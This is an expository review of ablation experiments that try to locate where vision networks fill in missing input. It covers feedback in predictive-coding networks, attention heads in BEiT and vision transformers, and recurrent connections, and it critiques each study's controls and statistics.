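# Ablation methods for locating where deep networks fill in missing input

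## What it means to fill in missing input and to remove part of a network

Deep neural networks that process images can often fill in content missing from their input. Ablation is one way to find which part of a network does this. A researcher disables a component of a trained network and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, give a simple example of filling in. They hid the middle of a straight line behind a square mask and had a network redraw the hidden region. The network generally drew something like a line through the gap. When they shifted the two visible pieces sideways against each other, the output often became a smear or a mark in the wrong place. So the output depends on how the visible pieces line up, not just on whether there is a dark line next to the hole.

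When a network fills in a gap between two visible ends, some part of it must carry information from those ends into the gap, and some part must turn that information into pixels. These may be different parts. In the version that Li and colleagues analyzed, the half of the network that produces the picture contains 128 units that move information between positions in the image. Another stack of layers comes before that half. Before searching through these components, researchers need to define filling in and decide what evidence would show that a part was responsible for it.

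### Four kinds of completion

Completion, informally called "filling in", means producing or inferring missing input from the input that is present. In the literature on human vision, Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, found that some research groups used "filling-in" only for surfaces and "completion" only for contours, while others used the two interchangeably. For work on networks, the bigger problem is that "completion" refers to at least four different things.

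An illusory contour is an edge that people perceive, or that a network reconstructs, where the image has none. The best-known example is the Kanizsa square, made of four black discs, each with a quarter cut out facing inwards. People see a light square lying on top of the discs, with sides that run across blank paper. Abutting gratings, which are sets of parallel lines displaced against each other, also produce an illusory border. Experimenters can't ask a network what it sees, so they have to measure something else instead. In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, Pang and colleagues (2021) measured how often their network classified the Kanizsa arrangement as a physical square. In *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested whether they could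 recognise digits defined only by displaced gratings. Li and colleagues masked the gaps between the discs and looked for edges in the reconstruction. These three measures could easily give conflicting results for the same network.

Amodal completion is treating a partly hidden object as whole without seeing the hidden part. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, distinguish it from illusory contours with a figure that contains both, in which a white triangle seems to lie on top of a black-outlined one. People seem to see the white triangle's edges, although nothing is there. They also assume that the black outline continues under the white triangle, but they don't see the covered parts. The evidence for amodal completion is therefore indirect. In one search task that Weil and Rees describe, people look for a notched circle among whole circles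 and squares. They take longer when the notch abuts a square, because the circle then looks whole and partly covered. The natural counterpart in a network would be an internal state closer to the one for the whole object than to the one for its visible fragments, even if the network never produces an image of the missing part.

Reconstruction of masked patches is the easiest of the four to score because it produces a picture that can be compared with what was behind the mask. But a network can do well at it with little grasp of objects or scenes. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, point out that a missing patch can often be recovered from its neighbours, and they hid most of each image in training for this reason. The masked line from the opening is an example of this task. The grey square in the published figures only marks the spot for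 the reader, and the network gets no input there. A person looking at the figure sees a line disappear behind a grey box and come out on the other side, which is a textbook example of amodal completion. The difference matters because, in human vision, the presence of a covering object at a suitable depth strongly influences whether people complete the shape behind it.

Then there is the recognition of an object from fragments, which may involve no completion. Peters and Kriegeskorte use "perceptual closure" for cases where people rely on knowledge of an object's appearance, as when a few black patches look like a face lit from the right. A network that attaches the label "face" to the same patches may have done nothing of the sort; it may have learned that patches in this arrangement go with this label. A similar doubt exists about people. Weil and Rees set out a theory on which the visual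 system does not fill a gap at all but ignores the absence and labels the region "more of the same". They also report the objection that people can experience separate fragments as one thing without completing anything, as with a group of dots that move together. (They go on to cite substantial evidence that for some kinds of filling-in, such as at the eye's blind spot, the brain does do something active.)

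### The networks and their parts

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using weights learned in training and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. In a convolutional network, the layers slide small filters across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small area of the image, and units in later layers respond to larger areas. The network therefore can't combine information from both ends of a wide gap until a later layer.

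A vision transformer has no such restriction. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers along with a code for its position. Attention heads then move information between positions. For each patch, a head computes a weight for every other patch and passes along a weighted mixture of their contents, so one end of a line can affect the other even in the first layer. A layer contains several heads side by side, followed by a small network that processes each position on its own. The heads and the small network all add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Because the final state is a sum, Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, can calculate which of two ways of filling a masked region one head's contribution favours.

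The network that redrew the line is a masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer in two parts that He and colleagues introduced. Training divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and hides a random 75 per cent of them, leaving 49. The encoder, the larger part, processes only those 49. A placeholder then fills each empty position. Every placeholder is the same learned list of numbers, and they differ only in the position code added to each. The decoder, a smaller transformer, takes the encoded patches and placeholders together and predicts pixel values for the whole image. The training error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels over the hidden patches only.

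In this layout, the encoder has no placeholder for a missing patch, so the content of a gap can form only in the decoder. The encoder may still contribute, because its many layers can relate the visible patches to one another before the decoder runs. He and colleagues note that at least one decoder layer is needed to pass information from visible patches to the placeholders. Other designs divide the work differently. BEiT, the transformer that Arnold and Gröbner studied, fills a masked patch by choosing from a fixed codebook of visual tokens rather than by predicting pixels.

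In the networks described so far, activity runs only from early layers to late ones. A feedback connection carries activity from a later layer back to an earlier one. A network with such connections processes the same image over several time steps, so the later layers' output at one step can alter what the early layers compute at the next. The MAE has no feedback connections and still completes lines, so not all completion in networks depends on feedback, but whether some kinds do is unresolved.

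Another tool that comes up repeatedly is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, used a probe to test whether vision transformers keep track of which patches belong to the same object. It takes the activations of two patches, $x$ and $y$, and computes $\sigma(xWy^\top + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A high value means the probe predicts that the patches belong to the same object. If a probe does well on new images, the activations contain the information it was trained to read. This doesn't show which component put the information there, so Tartaglini and Lepori used ablation to investigate that.

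### Ablation, step by step

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage tissue in a controlled way and observe what an animal can no longer do. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied it to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. They set all of one unit's incoming weights to zero, which in their network amounts to deleting the unit, and then retested the network.

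In general the procedure needs four choices: a component, something to put in place of its output, a set of inputs, and a score for the behaviour of interest. Zero is the simplest replacement and the component's average output is another common one; the choice can change the result. The researcher runs the intact network on all the inputs and averages the score, disables component $c$, runs the same inputs again, and subtracts:

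$$\text{effect}(c) = \text{score}_{\text{intact}} - \text{score}_{\text{without } c}$$

A positive effect means that the removal hurt performance. If the score is an error, where lower is better, the researcher reverses the subtraction. The researcher then restores the component, repeats the test on the next one, and finally ranks all the components by their effects.

Li and colleagues ablated each of the 128 attention heads in their MAE's decoder, which has eight layers of 16 heads. They set one head's output to zero at every position, then restored it before testing the next. Their inputs included 40 pictures of aligned contour segments with one segment masked, and they measured the squared error in the masked patch. The intact network's average error on these pictures was 0.0560. Disabling the head that a separate screening had ranked first raised the error to 0.0604, so that head's effect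 was 0.0044, or about 8 per cent of the original error.

The measured importance of a component always depends on the behaviour scored and the inputs used. The intact digit network classified 94.6 per cent of the test digits correctly. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a third lowered it by 11.6 points but mostly affected the digit 1, so that unit would have seemed vital in a test on 1s alone and might have been missed in a test without them. Meyes and colleagues also found a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Completion is especially hard to isolate, because removing a head that helps the network draw in general will also make it worse at drawing what is missing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own ablations.

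Two related practices are easy to confuse with this kind of ablation. Pruning also deletes parts of a trained network, but it aims to make the network smaller while keeping its performance, so it targets parts that can be removed with little effect. The other practice is the "ablation study" found in most engineering papers, in which researchers leave out a design feature, train the system again, and compare the results. He and colleagues, for instance, trained MAEs with decoders of different depths. A simple classifier reading the encoder's output reached 65.5 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection when the decoder had one layer and 73.5 per cent when it had eight. This score measures recognition, not how well the network fills in missing input. Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of their illusory-contour network, adding feedback connections in the third.

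It is clearer to call this retraining without the component. A network trained without feedback connections can learn another way of doing the task, whereas one that loses them after training has only what it already learned. Retraining tests whether a design needs the feature, while ablation tests whether a particular trained network relies on it. I don't expect the two results to match in general, and either is weak evidence for a claim about the other. Li and colleagues use the word "ablation" even more loosely when they describe training on images with scrambled global structure as ablating that structure, since this changes the training data and removes no component.

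### What "where" can mean

Even a clean ablation result shows where a network fills in missing input only at the level of detail the researcher chose. The location can be a layer, a single attention head, a type of connection such as feedback, or, in a network that runs over several steps, a point in time. Filling-in can also be located in time in people. Weil and Rees cite brain imaging work in which the response to a partly covered figure reflected its physical properties within the first 100 milliseconds and the completed shape by about 250 milliseconds.

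The different senses can give different answers about one network. Arnold and Gröbner showed BEiT a dart, a triangle with a notch cut into one side, and masked the notch. BEiT tended to complete the triangle. Layer by layer, the running total hardly favoured either shape until the very end, so by that measure the last layer settles the prediction. Yet when they reduced the output of one attention head near the input to 0.3 of its normal strength, the prediction shifted towards keeping the notch. (Ablation proper would reduce it to 0.) Both findings can be true, since an early component can affect the prediction in a way that becomes visible only much later. A claim that completion "happens in" some place is incomplete unless the writer specifies which sense is meant.

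Published work suggests three answers to where networks fill in missing input. The first is that feedback connections do it, by carrying information about the whole image from later layers to earlier ones and changing their activity at the spot where input is missing. The second is that a few specialised parts do it, such as a handful of attention heads that respond when a curve continues from one patch into the next. The third is that many parts do it together, with different heads mattering for different tasks and no small set accounting for completion in general.

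## The case that feedback connections do the filling in

The best ablation evidence for feedback comes from *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*. Pang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with feedback connections and showed it Kanizsa squares. The illusion disappeared when they switched the feedback off. Earlier work that they cite gave them some reason to expect this. Baker and colleagues had trained AlexNet, a feedforward convolutional network, to tell thin shapes from fat ones, with both real and illusory outlines. AlexNet got the answers right, but its decisions depended on which way the notched discs pointed, while the empty region between the discs is critical to people's decisions.

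### The update rule

The network has three encoding layers, $e_1$ to $e_3$, and treats the input image as $e_0$. Three decoding layers run the other way, and each uses the activity of one encoding layer to predict the activity of the layer below. The design follows predictive coding, a theory of the visual cortex that Rao and Ballard put forward in 1999, in which prediction errors adjust the activity at each level. An image first passes through the encoding layers once, as in any feedforward network. After that, the network updates every layer repeatedly by this rule:

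$$e_n(t+1) = \beta\, f_n + \lambda\, d_n + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t) - \alpha\, g_n$$

The network's weights stay fixed during these updates and only the activities change.

The first term is the feedforward drive, with $\beta = 0.2$. It brings in whatever the layer below currently contains: $f_n = [W^f_{n-1,n}\,e_{n-1}(t+1)]_+$, where $W^f$ holds the feedforward weights and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero. The second is the feedback, with $\lambda = 0.1$. It pulls the layer towards $d_n = [W^b_{n+1,n}\,e_{n+1}(t)]_+$, the prediction that the layer above makes through the feedback weights $W^b$. The third is a memory term, which keeps part of the layer's previous state. At these settings a layer's next state is 20 per cent input from below, 10 per cent prediction from above and 70 per cent what it already was. (The top layer has nothing above it and gets no feedback.)

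Pang and colleagues call the last term, with $\alpha = 0.1$, feedforward error correction. The error $\epsilon_{n-1}$ is the squared difference between the activity of layer $n-1$ and layer $n$'s prediction of it. The gradient of this error with respect to the activity of layer $n$ is $g_n$, and subtracting it moves layer $n$ towards a state that would predict the layer below more accurately. For the first encoding layer, the layer below is the image, so this term ties the network's activity to what the image actually contains.

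The paper's appendix shows that this correction also passes through the feedback weights. Setting $\lambda$ to zero therefore leaves those weights connected, but it stops a later layer's activity from changing an earlier layer, which is the route that matters for this view.

### The Kanizsa test

Pang and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct images from CIFAR-100, a collection of natural photographs 32 pixels across, with ten update steps per image. Then they added a classifier and trained the whole network on 10,000 synthetic pictures, half with a real square and half with four notched discs turned at random. They kept two arrangements of the discs out of training. One had all four notches facing inwards, which makes the Kanizsa square, and the other had them all facing outwards, which gives people no illusion although the parts are the same. The results are averages over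 nine trained networks.

Pang and colleagues' first measure is the probability that the classifier gives to "square". After the initial feedforward pass, it was 0.000 for the inward-facing discs and 0.001 for the outward-facing ones. By step 100 it had risen to 0.478 and 0.201, respectively, compared with 1.000 for real squares and 0.000 for randomly turned discs. They also trained three purely feedforward networks, two of them with about as many weights as the feedback network. All three gave "square" a probability of roughly 0.002 for both the inward-facing and outward-facing discs.

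The probability of 0.478 for the illusory figure is still less than half. Pang and colleagues reasonably reply that people who see the illusion also know that the picture contains no actual square. The 0.201 for the figure without an illusion is more of a problem, because it means that the updates push even that figure some way towards "square". Only the difference of about 0.28 is specific to the illusory figure.

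The second measure used the image that the network reconstructs from its first layer. It compared the brightness of pixels just inside the place where the square's edge would run with that of pixels just outside it. The two are equal in the input. In the reconstruction of the Kanizsa figure, they differed by about 0.02, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white, and in the direction that people report. This was 5 to 10 times the difference for the control figures, but far less than the 0.3 to 0.6 that a real square gives. The reconstruction contains a reliable but faint trace of a square.

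### Switching off one term at a time

Pang and colleagues then set the coefficients to zero one at a time in the trained networks. With $\lambda = 0$, the illusion vanished. Setting $\beta = 0$ after the initial pass weakened the illusion but did not remove it. The update rule suggests why $\beta$ mattered. Feedback changes the lower layers, but the classifier reads the top layer, and those changes reach it mainly through the feedforward drive.

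Removing the error correction had the opposite effect. With $\alpha = 0$, the probability of "square" hardly changed, but the brightness difference grew strongly, mainly for the inward-facing discs. When Pang and colleagues increased $\alpha$, both measures fell. They reason that an illusory square is, strictly speaking, a mistake in reconstructing the image, and the $\alpha$ term exists to correct such mistakes.

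The three removals each had a different effect, and only removing feedback abolished the illusion. This makes the $\lambda$ result more convincing, because if every disturbance of the updates had destroyed the illusion, its loss under $\lambda = 0$ would have been weak evidence that feedback does the filling in.

### Training without the feedback

Next, Pang and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, each without one of the terms. The results were largely the same. Networks without feedback showed no illusion, and a larger $\alpha$ weakened the illusion, more so when it was used in training than when it was applied only at test time.

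Retraining the network after ablation gave its remaining parts a chance to learn to produce the illusion. The illusion still didn't return, which is some evidence that the design itself needs feedback. If it had returned, feedback would have been one of several solutions, and the one this network happened to use.

Pang and colleagues describe this as testing the "best possible model without each component", which is too strong, because the retrained networks were only the best that one training procedure found for three layers of small filters. More importantly, the training doesn't reward the illusion. The network learns to reconstruct photographs and to separate real squares from randomly turned discs, and it can do both without completing anything. Training a network without feedback therefore rewards it for finding another way to reconstruct photographs, but not for finding another way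 to produce Kanizsa squares. So the retraining result doesn't establish that feedforward layers couldn't learn to complete the figure if trained to.

Feedback alone wasn't enough either. When Pang and colleagues skipped the photographs and trained the network only on the synthetic shapes, it treated inward-facing and outward-facing discs alike. The feedback connections have to carry something learned from natural images, presumably that aligned edges tend to belong to one contour.

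### The larger network

In the same paper, Pang and colleagues repeated the test on VGG, an older and deeper network with eight convolutional layers. They kept its feedforward weights fixed after ordinary training on photograph classification, added feedback connections that each spanned two convolutional layers, and trained those connections to reconstruct photographs in a single step. The network had never been trained on the synthetic squares or notched discs, yet the brightness difference for the Kanizsa figure rose well above the controls over successive steps before gradually fading. This result is hard to attribute to training on the shapes task.

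The ablation in VGG shows only that the initial feedforward pass contains no illusion, which is useful to know but could be learned from that pass alone. Pang and colleagues used what they had learned on the small network to choose settings that favour the illusion: $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Because $\alpha$ is already zero, removing feedback by setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only the feedforward drive and the memory in the update rule. The drive repeats what the initial pass computed and the memory preserves it, so the activity never changes, as Pang and colleagues note in a caption.

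### What setting λ to zero leaves open

A smaller complication is that setting $\lambda$ to zero in the three-layer network removes the feedback but also makes the network slower to change. By the printed equation, the memory weight is $1 - \beta - \lambda$, so it rises from 0.7 to 0.8. This slowness probably doesn't explain the missing illusion, because setting $\beta$ to zero raises the memory weight further, to 0.9, and part of the illusion survives. A hundred steps should also be enough for a slightly slower network to show some effect if anything other than feedback were producing it.

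A bigger issue is that the architecture guaranteed much of the result. The filters are 5 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so a unit in the first layer responds to a patch of the image 5 pixels across, a unit in the second to 13 pixels, and a unit in the third to 29 of the image's 32. Unless the figure is very small, a first-layer unit halfway along one side of the illusory square receives only blank background. The reconstruction depends on that first layer. If no later layer can influence the unit, it gets almost no information about the discs at the corners, because the $\alpha$ term spreads information sideways by only a few pixels per step. The brightness effect therefore almost had to disappear with $\lambda = 0$.

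The classifier result isn't guaranteed in this way. Third-layer units cover nearly the whole figure after a single feedforward pass, and the classifier combines all of them. Those units could in principle respond to four aligned corners as they do to a square, but they don't in the feedback network before its updates begin or in the three feedforward networks. This is the stronger half of the evidence, although the training task again gives a feedforward network no reason to treat notched discs as anything else.

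The ablation identifies a type of connection but doesn't locate completion in a layer. The network has two feedback connections, one from the third layer to the second and one from the second to the first, and Pang and colleagues switched off both together. Cutting them separately would be an easy follow-up. Without the lower connection, the brightness effect should disappear, because the first layer would receive no feedback. The classifier might still lean towards "square", since the third layer could still change the second. If so, the two measures would locate "the illusion" in different places.

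### A gap made by removing input

An older model of the eye's blind spot uses nearly the same equations. Raman and Sarkar (2016), in *Predictive Coding*, trained a network with an input level, a first level of nine modules that each cover a patch 12 pixels across, and a second level that covers the full 30 pixels. After training on natural images, they set to zero the feedforward weights that carry prediction errors from the central 8 by 8 pixels. The network then receives no information about what is in that region, so nothing corrects its predictions there.

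Raman and Sarkar showed the network a horizontal bar with one end fixed outside the gap and moved the other end across. While the moving end was inside the gap, the first-level units for that region responded weakly. Once it emerged on the far side, their response jumped, and the image rebuilt from their activity contained a continuous bar. The response to both visible pieces together was clearly larger than the sum of the responses to each alone. When one piece was shifted up or down, the completion faded. Recordings from monkeys show a similar jump.

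This fits well with the $\alpha$ result. Raman and Sarkar removed a signal at one spot, and Pang and colleagues removed one everywhere, but both signals correct a prediction against the input. In both models, expectations are more visible where that correction is missing.

Raman and Sarkar removed input to create a gap but never removed the top-down prediction that they credit with filling it. This omission matters because the central module covers 12 pixels and the gap only 8, so the module still receives input from a rim 2 pixels wide. A first-level unit tuned to long horizontal bars could respond to the two ends of the bar visible in that rim and reconstruct the whole bar without top-down prediction. Raman and Sarkar don't rule out a contribution from connections within the first level. Turning off the top-down term in their model would settle whether the first level can fill the gap alone.

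### Feedback, or recurrence of any kind?

Much of the other evidence cited for feedback is evidence for recurrence in general, meaning any connections that let a network keep processing an image after the first pass. These include feedback connections from later layers and lateral connections, which link units within a layer.

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) first tested how well people recognise objects from scattered fragments. Volunteers sorted pictures of objects into five categories, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. They were right 80 per cent of the time when about 35 per cent of the object was visible, and 59 per cent of the time when about 10 per cent was visible. In some trials a noise pattern replaced the picture after 25 to 150 milliseconds. This technique, called backward masking, is supposed to interrupt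 later processing while leaving the first feedforward sweep mostly intact. The noise affected recognition of whole objects only at the shortest delays, but it severely impaired recognition of fragments at delays up to 100 milliseconds.

Electrode recordings from the brains of epilepsy patients fit this result, because responses that distinguished between objects came later for fragments than for whole objects. Masking also tended to impair recognition more for images with later responses, though the correlation was modest (0.37). Together, these findings suggest that recognising fragments takes extra processing. They don't show which connections do it, because a mask would interrupt both lateral and feedback processing.

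Tang and colleagues built a network whose only recurrent connections are lateral, so no activity travels back to an earlier layer. They took AlexNet and linked the 4,096 units of its last layer before the output to one another. They set the new weights so that the pattern for each whole object became an attractor, a state towards which nearby states drift. When the network was given fragments, its activity moved towards the patterns of whole objects, and its accuracy rose significantly, to 57 per cent. Feeding in the noise pattern after two steps cut accuracy to 37 per cent. The result shows that recurrence can complete a representation, although the researchers had stored the completed patterns in the network. If anything, it counts against the idea that top-down feedback is the only way to do this.

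In *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (2019), Ernst, Triesch and Burwick compared the kinds of connection directly. They trained small networks to name a digit that stood behind other digits, then tracked the last hidden layer over four time steps. Its activity moved closer to the pattern for the target digit alone, relative to the patterns for the digits in front. That is roughly the evidence one would want for amodal completion in a network, but suppressing the response to the digits in front would also bring the activity closer to the target pattern, without filling in anything that was missing. The recurrent connections may work this way, since their weights summed to slightly less than zero and the paper's title refers to "discounting occluders".

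The same three authors then tried handwritten digits and household objects. Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019), in *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects*, found these error rates:

| Connections | Digits, one view | Objects, one view | Objects, two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | 12.6% | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| Feedforward only, twice the filters | 11.9% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
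| Feedforward and top-down | 10.6% | 19.6% | 7.0% |
| Feedforward and lateral | 8.7% | 18.9% | 6.4% |
| All three | 8.7% | 18.2% | 6.2% |

Lateral connections help more than top-down ones in every column. With two views of each object, the top-down network does worse than the larger feedforward network, but it also has only about half as many weights as that network and about a third fewer than the lateral one. Ernst and colleagues suggest in the earlier paper that top-down signals lose detail as they pass through a later layer and back. Adding top-down connections to a network that already has lateral ones still brings a small gain on the household objects, but none on the digits.

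These comparisons are between networks trained separately with different connections, so they show what each design can learn. They also measure recognition, not filling in. A fairer comparison would be to train a Kanizsa network with lateral connections instead of feedback and then ablate it, as Pang and colleagues did with their network.

### Newer tests

Two recent papers take the idea beyond Kanizsa squares. *BRICE* (Wang, Li and Tang, 2026) applies almost the same update rule to point clouds, which describe a solid object by a few thousand points on its surface. A scanner that sees an object from one side records only some of these points, and the network has to produce the rest. This task has a right answer, unlike filling in a Kanizsa square. Wang and colleagues replaced the encoder of an existing completion network with a three-layer recurrent one. The average error, based on squared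 distances between each point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, fell from $5.46 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5.29 \times 10^{-4}$, but returned to $5.46 \times 10^{-4}$ with $\lambda = 0$.

That is a gain of about 3 per cent, and it disappears without the feedback. The new encoder also triples the number of weights, from 5.7 to 17.5 million, but the $\lambda = 0$ result is evidence that size alone doesn't explain the gain, since switching off a coefficient leaves most of the added network in place. If Wang and colleagues retrained each variant, as is usual in engineering papers, their experiment is a retraining comparison, not an ablation. On one of their three completion datasets, the recurrent encoder made two of the seven networks they tried worse.

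Removing the $\alpha$ term raised the point-cloud network's error to 5.48, whereas in the Kanizsa network it strengthened the illusion. These findings are compatible. The Kanizsa measures increase with departures from the image, which the $\alpha$ term suppresses, while the point-cloud score measures accuracy, which the term should improve by keeping the encoder faithful to the visible points. So whether a component "helps completion" can depend on whether the score measures departure from the input or accuracy. However, a difference of 0.02 from the original point-cloud network is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

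Zhang and colleagues built feedback into a network that recognizes digits defined only by displaced gratings. In a survey they cite of 109 convolutional networks and transformers, the vast majority performed close to guessing on this task. Their network does considerably better, but its success can't be credited to feedback alone because it has other unusual features. Its early filters cover several scales at once, which Zhang and colleagues call essential, and it learns to detect edges as well as name the digits. Part of their case for feedback is evidence that neurons in the early visual cortex stop responding to an illusory contour once the visible parts are too far apart, although people still see it. If feedback is what lets people see these contours, it should help a network most where the gaps are wide.

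They also criticise the Kanizsa network for averaging the outputs of nine sub-models to reach a decision, but this seems to be a misreading. Pang and colleagues trained nine separate networks and reported their average performance to check that the effect didn't depend on one lucky training run.

Masked transformers complete contours and, as Li and colleagues report, Kanizsa-type boundaries without any feedback connections. This is the hardest result for the feedback view to explain. Tang and colleagues point out that a recurrent network running for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with an extra layer for each step, so a deep transformer might do in successive layers what a shallow recurrent network does in successive steps. That could explain how both perform the same computation, but it would not place the computation in feedback connections, because a transformer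 has no connections from later layers to earlier ones to ablate. A transformer also has less need for such connections, because an attention head can draw information from across the image within a single layer, whereas in the Kanizsa network information about distant discs can reach a first-layer unit quickly only from higher layers.

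## The case that a few attention heads or neurons do it

In a transformer, researchers can switch off attention heads one at a time. If only a few heads filled in missing input, researchers would know where completion happens, and that would be useful in practice. Arnold and Gröbner point to medical imaging, where a network can do harm by smoothing over a dent in an outline that matters for a diagnosis. Someone who knew which heads did the smoothing could turn them down without changing the rest of the network.

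### A head that tilts BEiT towards convex shapes

Arnold and Gröbner tested BEiT on 10,000 generated pictures of a black dart on white, with random positions, sizes, orientations and angles. For each dart $S$ they computed the convex hull $H(S)$, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the dart. They then masked the patches covering the notch, $M = H(S) \setminus S$, which is the part of the hull outside the dart. BEiT fills these patches using entries from its codebook. Black entries turn the dart into a triangle, which is convex, while white entries preserve the dart.

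BEiT's last step multiplies the final total in the residual stream by a matrix $W$, which gives every codebook entry a score. To see which way one head pushes the answer, Arnold and Gröbner multiplied its contribution by the same matrix. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with output $o_{l,h}$, they computed

$$\text{attribution}(l,h) = (o_{l,h}^\top W)[T_{\text{black}}] - (o_{l,h}^\top W)[T_{\text{white}}]$$

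where $T_{\text{black}}$ and $T_{\text{white}}$ are the two sets of codebook entries. A positive value is a push towards the triangle and a negative value is a push towards the dart.

Almost all the heads in the early layers scored close to zero. The exception was L0H9 (head 9 in layer 0, counting from zero), which pushed weakly but consistently towards the triangle. Heads in the later layers pushed more strongly and often in opposite directions. L9H6, for instance, pushed towards keeping the notch, but the heads pushing the other way outweighed it.

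Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of single heads by a factor $\alpha$, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. A factor above 1 amplifies the head's output, and a negative factor reverses it. They compared BEiT's predicted probabilities for the masked patches with two ideal answers, a filled triangle and an intact dart, using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is high when two probability distributions are alike. By this measure, reducing L0H9 to $\alpha = 0.3$ moved the predictions from nearer the triangle to nearer the dart, and the notch reappeared in the reconstructed picture.

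They plot these effects but don't give numbers in the text for the size of L0H9's push, how far the similarity moved, or what share of the darts changed sides, so it is hard to judge how much of BEiT's preference depends on this head.

L0H9 can change the answer despite its weak push, likely because the attribution counts only the direct path from a head to the output. A head in the first layer also alters the input to every later layer, and most of L0H9's influence probably takes that route. This fits Arnold and Gröbner's description of the head as an early "seed". It also makes their attribution a poor way to find such heads, since another early head could have no direct push and still matter just as much. They scaled several candidates but describe the outcome only for L0H9, so we don't know whether turning down another head in the first layer would have done the same.

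The scoring is also open to doubt because the triangle is always the black answer. Any head that pushed masked patches towards black, for instance by copying the colour of neighbouring patches, would count as favouring convex shapes. Testing white darts on a black ground would expose a head that simply favours black. Masking patches just outside a black triangle, where the convex answer is white, would expose a head that copies its neighbours. Arnold and Gröbner report neither test.

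Even if L0H9 carries a preference for convex shapes, it isn't necessary for completion. With the head turned down, BEiT still filled every masked patch with something sensible. The head affects which of two completions BEiT produces. Arnold and Gröbner also give a few heads a smaller role than their summary suggests. They credit "a discrete set of attention heads", but they also argue that the bias builds up collectively and gradually across the whole depth of the network. They acknowledge that they studied one model and only synthetic shapes.

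### Heads that follow an outline from patch to patch

Tartaglini and Lepori looked at seven vision transformers, so their result depends less on the quirks of one network. They used an MAE and two versions of DINO, which all learn from images without labels; two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and two networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Each network has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads.

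Tartaglini and Lepori borrowed the design of their same-object probe from *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025). The test pictures contained two identical coloured blobs 5 to 12 pixels apart, so the blobs couldn't be distinguished by colour or shape, and nearness didn't reliably show whether two parts belonged to the same blob.

They then broke the blobs' outlines, either by rotating each patch in place or by shuffling an object's patches among the positions they occupied. For the MAE, the probe's best accuracy was 99.0 per cent on whole blobs and 87.3 per cent on scrambled ones. Across the seven networks, the difference ranged from 6 to 12 percentage points. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the probe kept most of its advantage over guessing without a continuous outline.

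To find heads that respond to continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori took a picture of a single blob, picked one patch on its edge and slid it out of line by $t$ pixels. They recorded the most attention that any neighbouring edge patch paid to it, $A_{\text{aligned}}(t)$. Then they rotated the sliding patch by a quarter turn in either direction, which keeps its pixels but breaks the curve, and recorded the same quantity, $A_{\text{rotated}}(t)$. The continuity index is the ratio of the two, with a floor of 1:

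$$S(t) = \max\left(1, \frac{A_{\text{aligned}}(t)}{A_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right)$$

An index of 8 at $t = 0$ means that the head's attention to a patch is eight times as high when the patch continues the curve as when it is turned. In the highest-scoring heads, the index peaked when the patch was exactly in line and fell steadily as the patch moved out of line.

Most of these heads were in the first four layers. In the ImageNet networks they clustered in layers 1 and 2, while in the MAE and DINOv2 they continued through layers 4 and 5. Two untrained networks scored 1 everywhere except in the first layer, so the heads acquire this behaviour in training.

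Heads that scored high on one set of pictures also tended to score high on others. Tartaglini and Lepori computed the index for every head on blobs, open curves, and photographed objects from ImageNet, and the average correlation between pairs of sets was 0.664. This is good evidence that the heads respond to more than some peculiarity of computer-drawn blobs. But a correlation of that size leaves more than half the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, and a few very high scores can account for much of the correlation.

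For the ablation, they took the five heads with the highest index in the layers up to the one being probed and replaced each head's output with its average. They defined selectivity as the difference between the probe's drop in accuracy on whole blobs and its drop on scrambled ones. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of five heads, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. Ablating the continuity heads was typically more selective than ablating the random sets in at least one layer of each network.

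A result that holds in "at least one layer" is easy to get by chance. The paper's main figure shows only the most selective layer for each network, and the appendix compares every layer with the middle half of the random results. If the continuity heads were no different from random ones, they would still land above that middle half a quarter of the time in any given layer. Over 12 independent layers, the chance of this happening at least once would be $1 - 0.75^{12}$, or about 97 per cent. The true figure is lower because the layers aren't independent (many of the same heads are ablated for each), but a single good layer is still weak evidence. However, Tartaglini and Lepori point out that many of the networks have far more than five continuity heads, so some random sets probably included a few, which would make the control harder to beat. They call the results "somewhat preliminary", which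 is fair.

The MAE's probe also has more accuracy to lose on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. An ablation that removed a fifth of its above-chance accuracy on both would lower accuracy by nearly 10 points on whole blobs and a little over 7 on scrambled ones. The selectivity would be more than 2 points, even though the damage was proportionally the same. The random sets correct for this to some extent, since ablating them would produce a similar difference.

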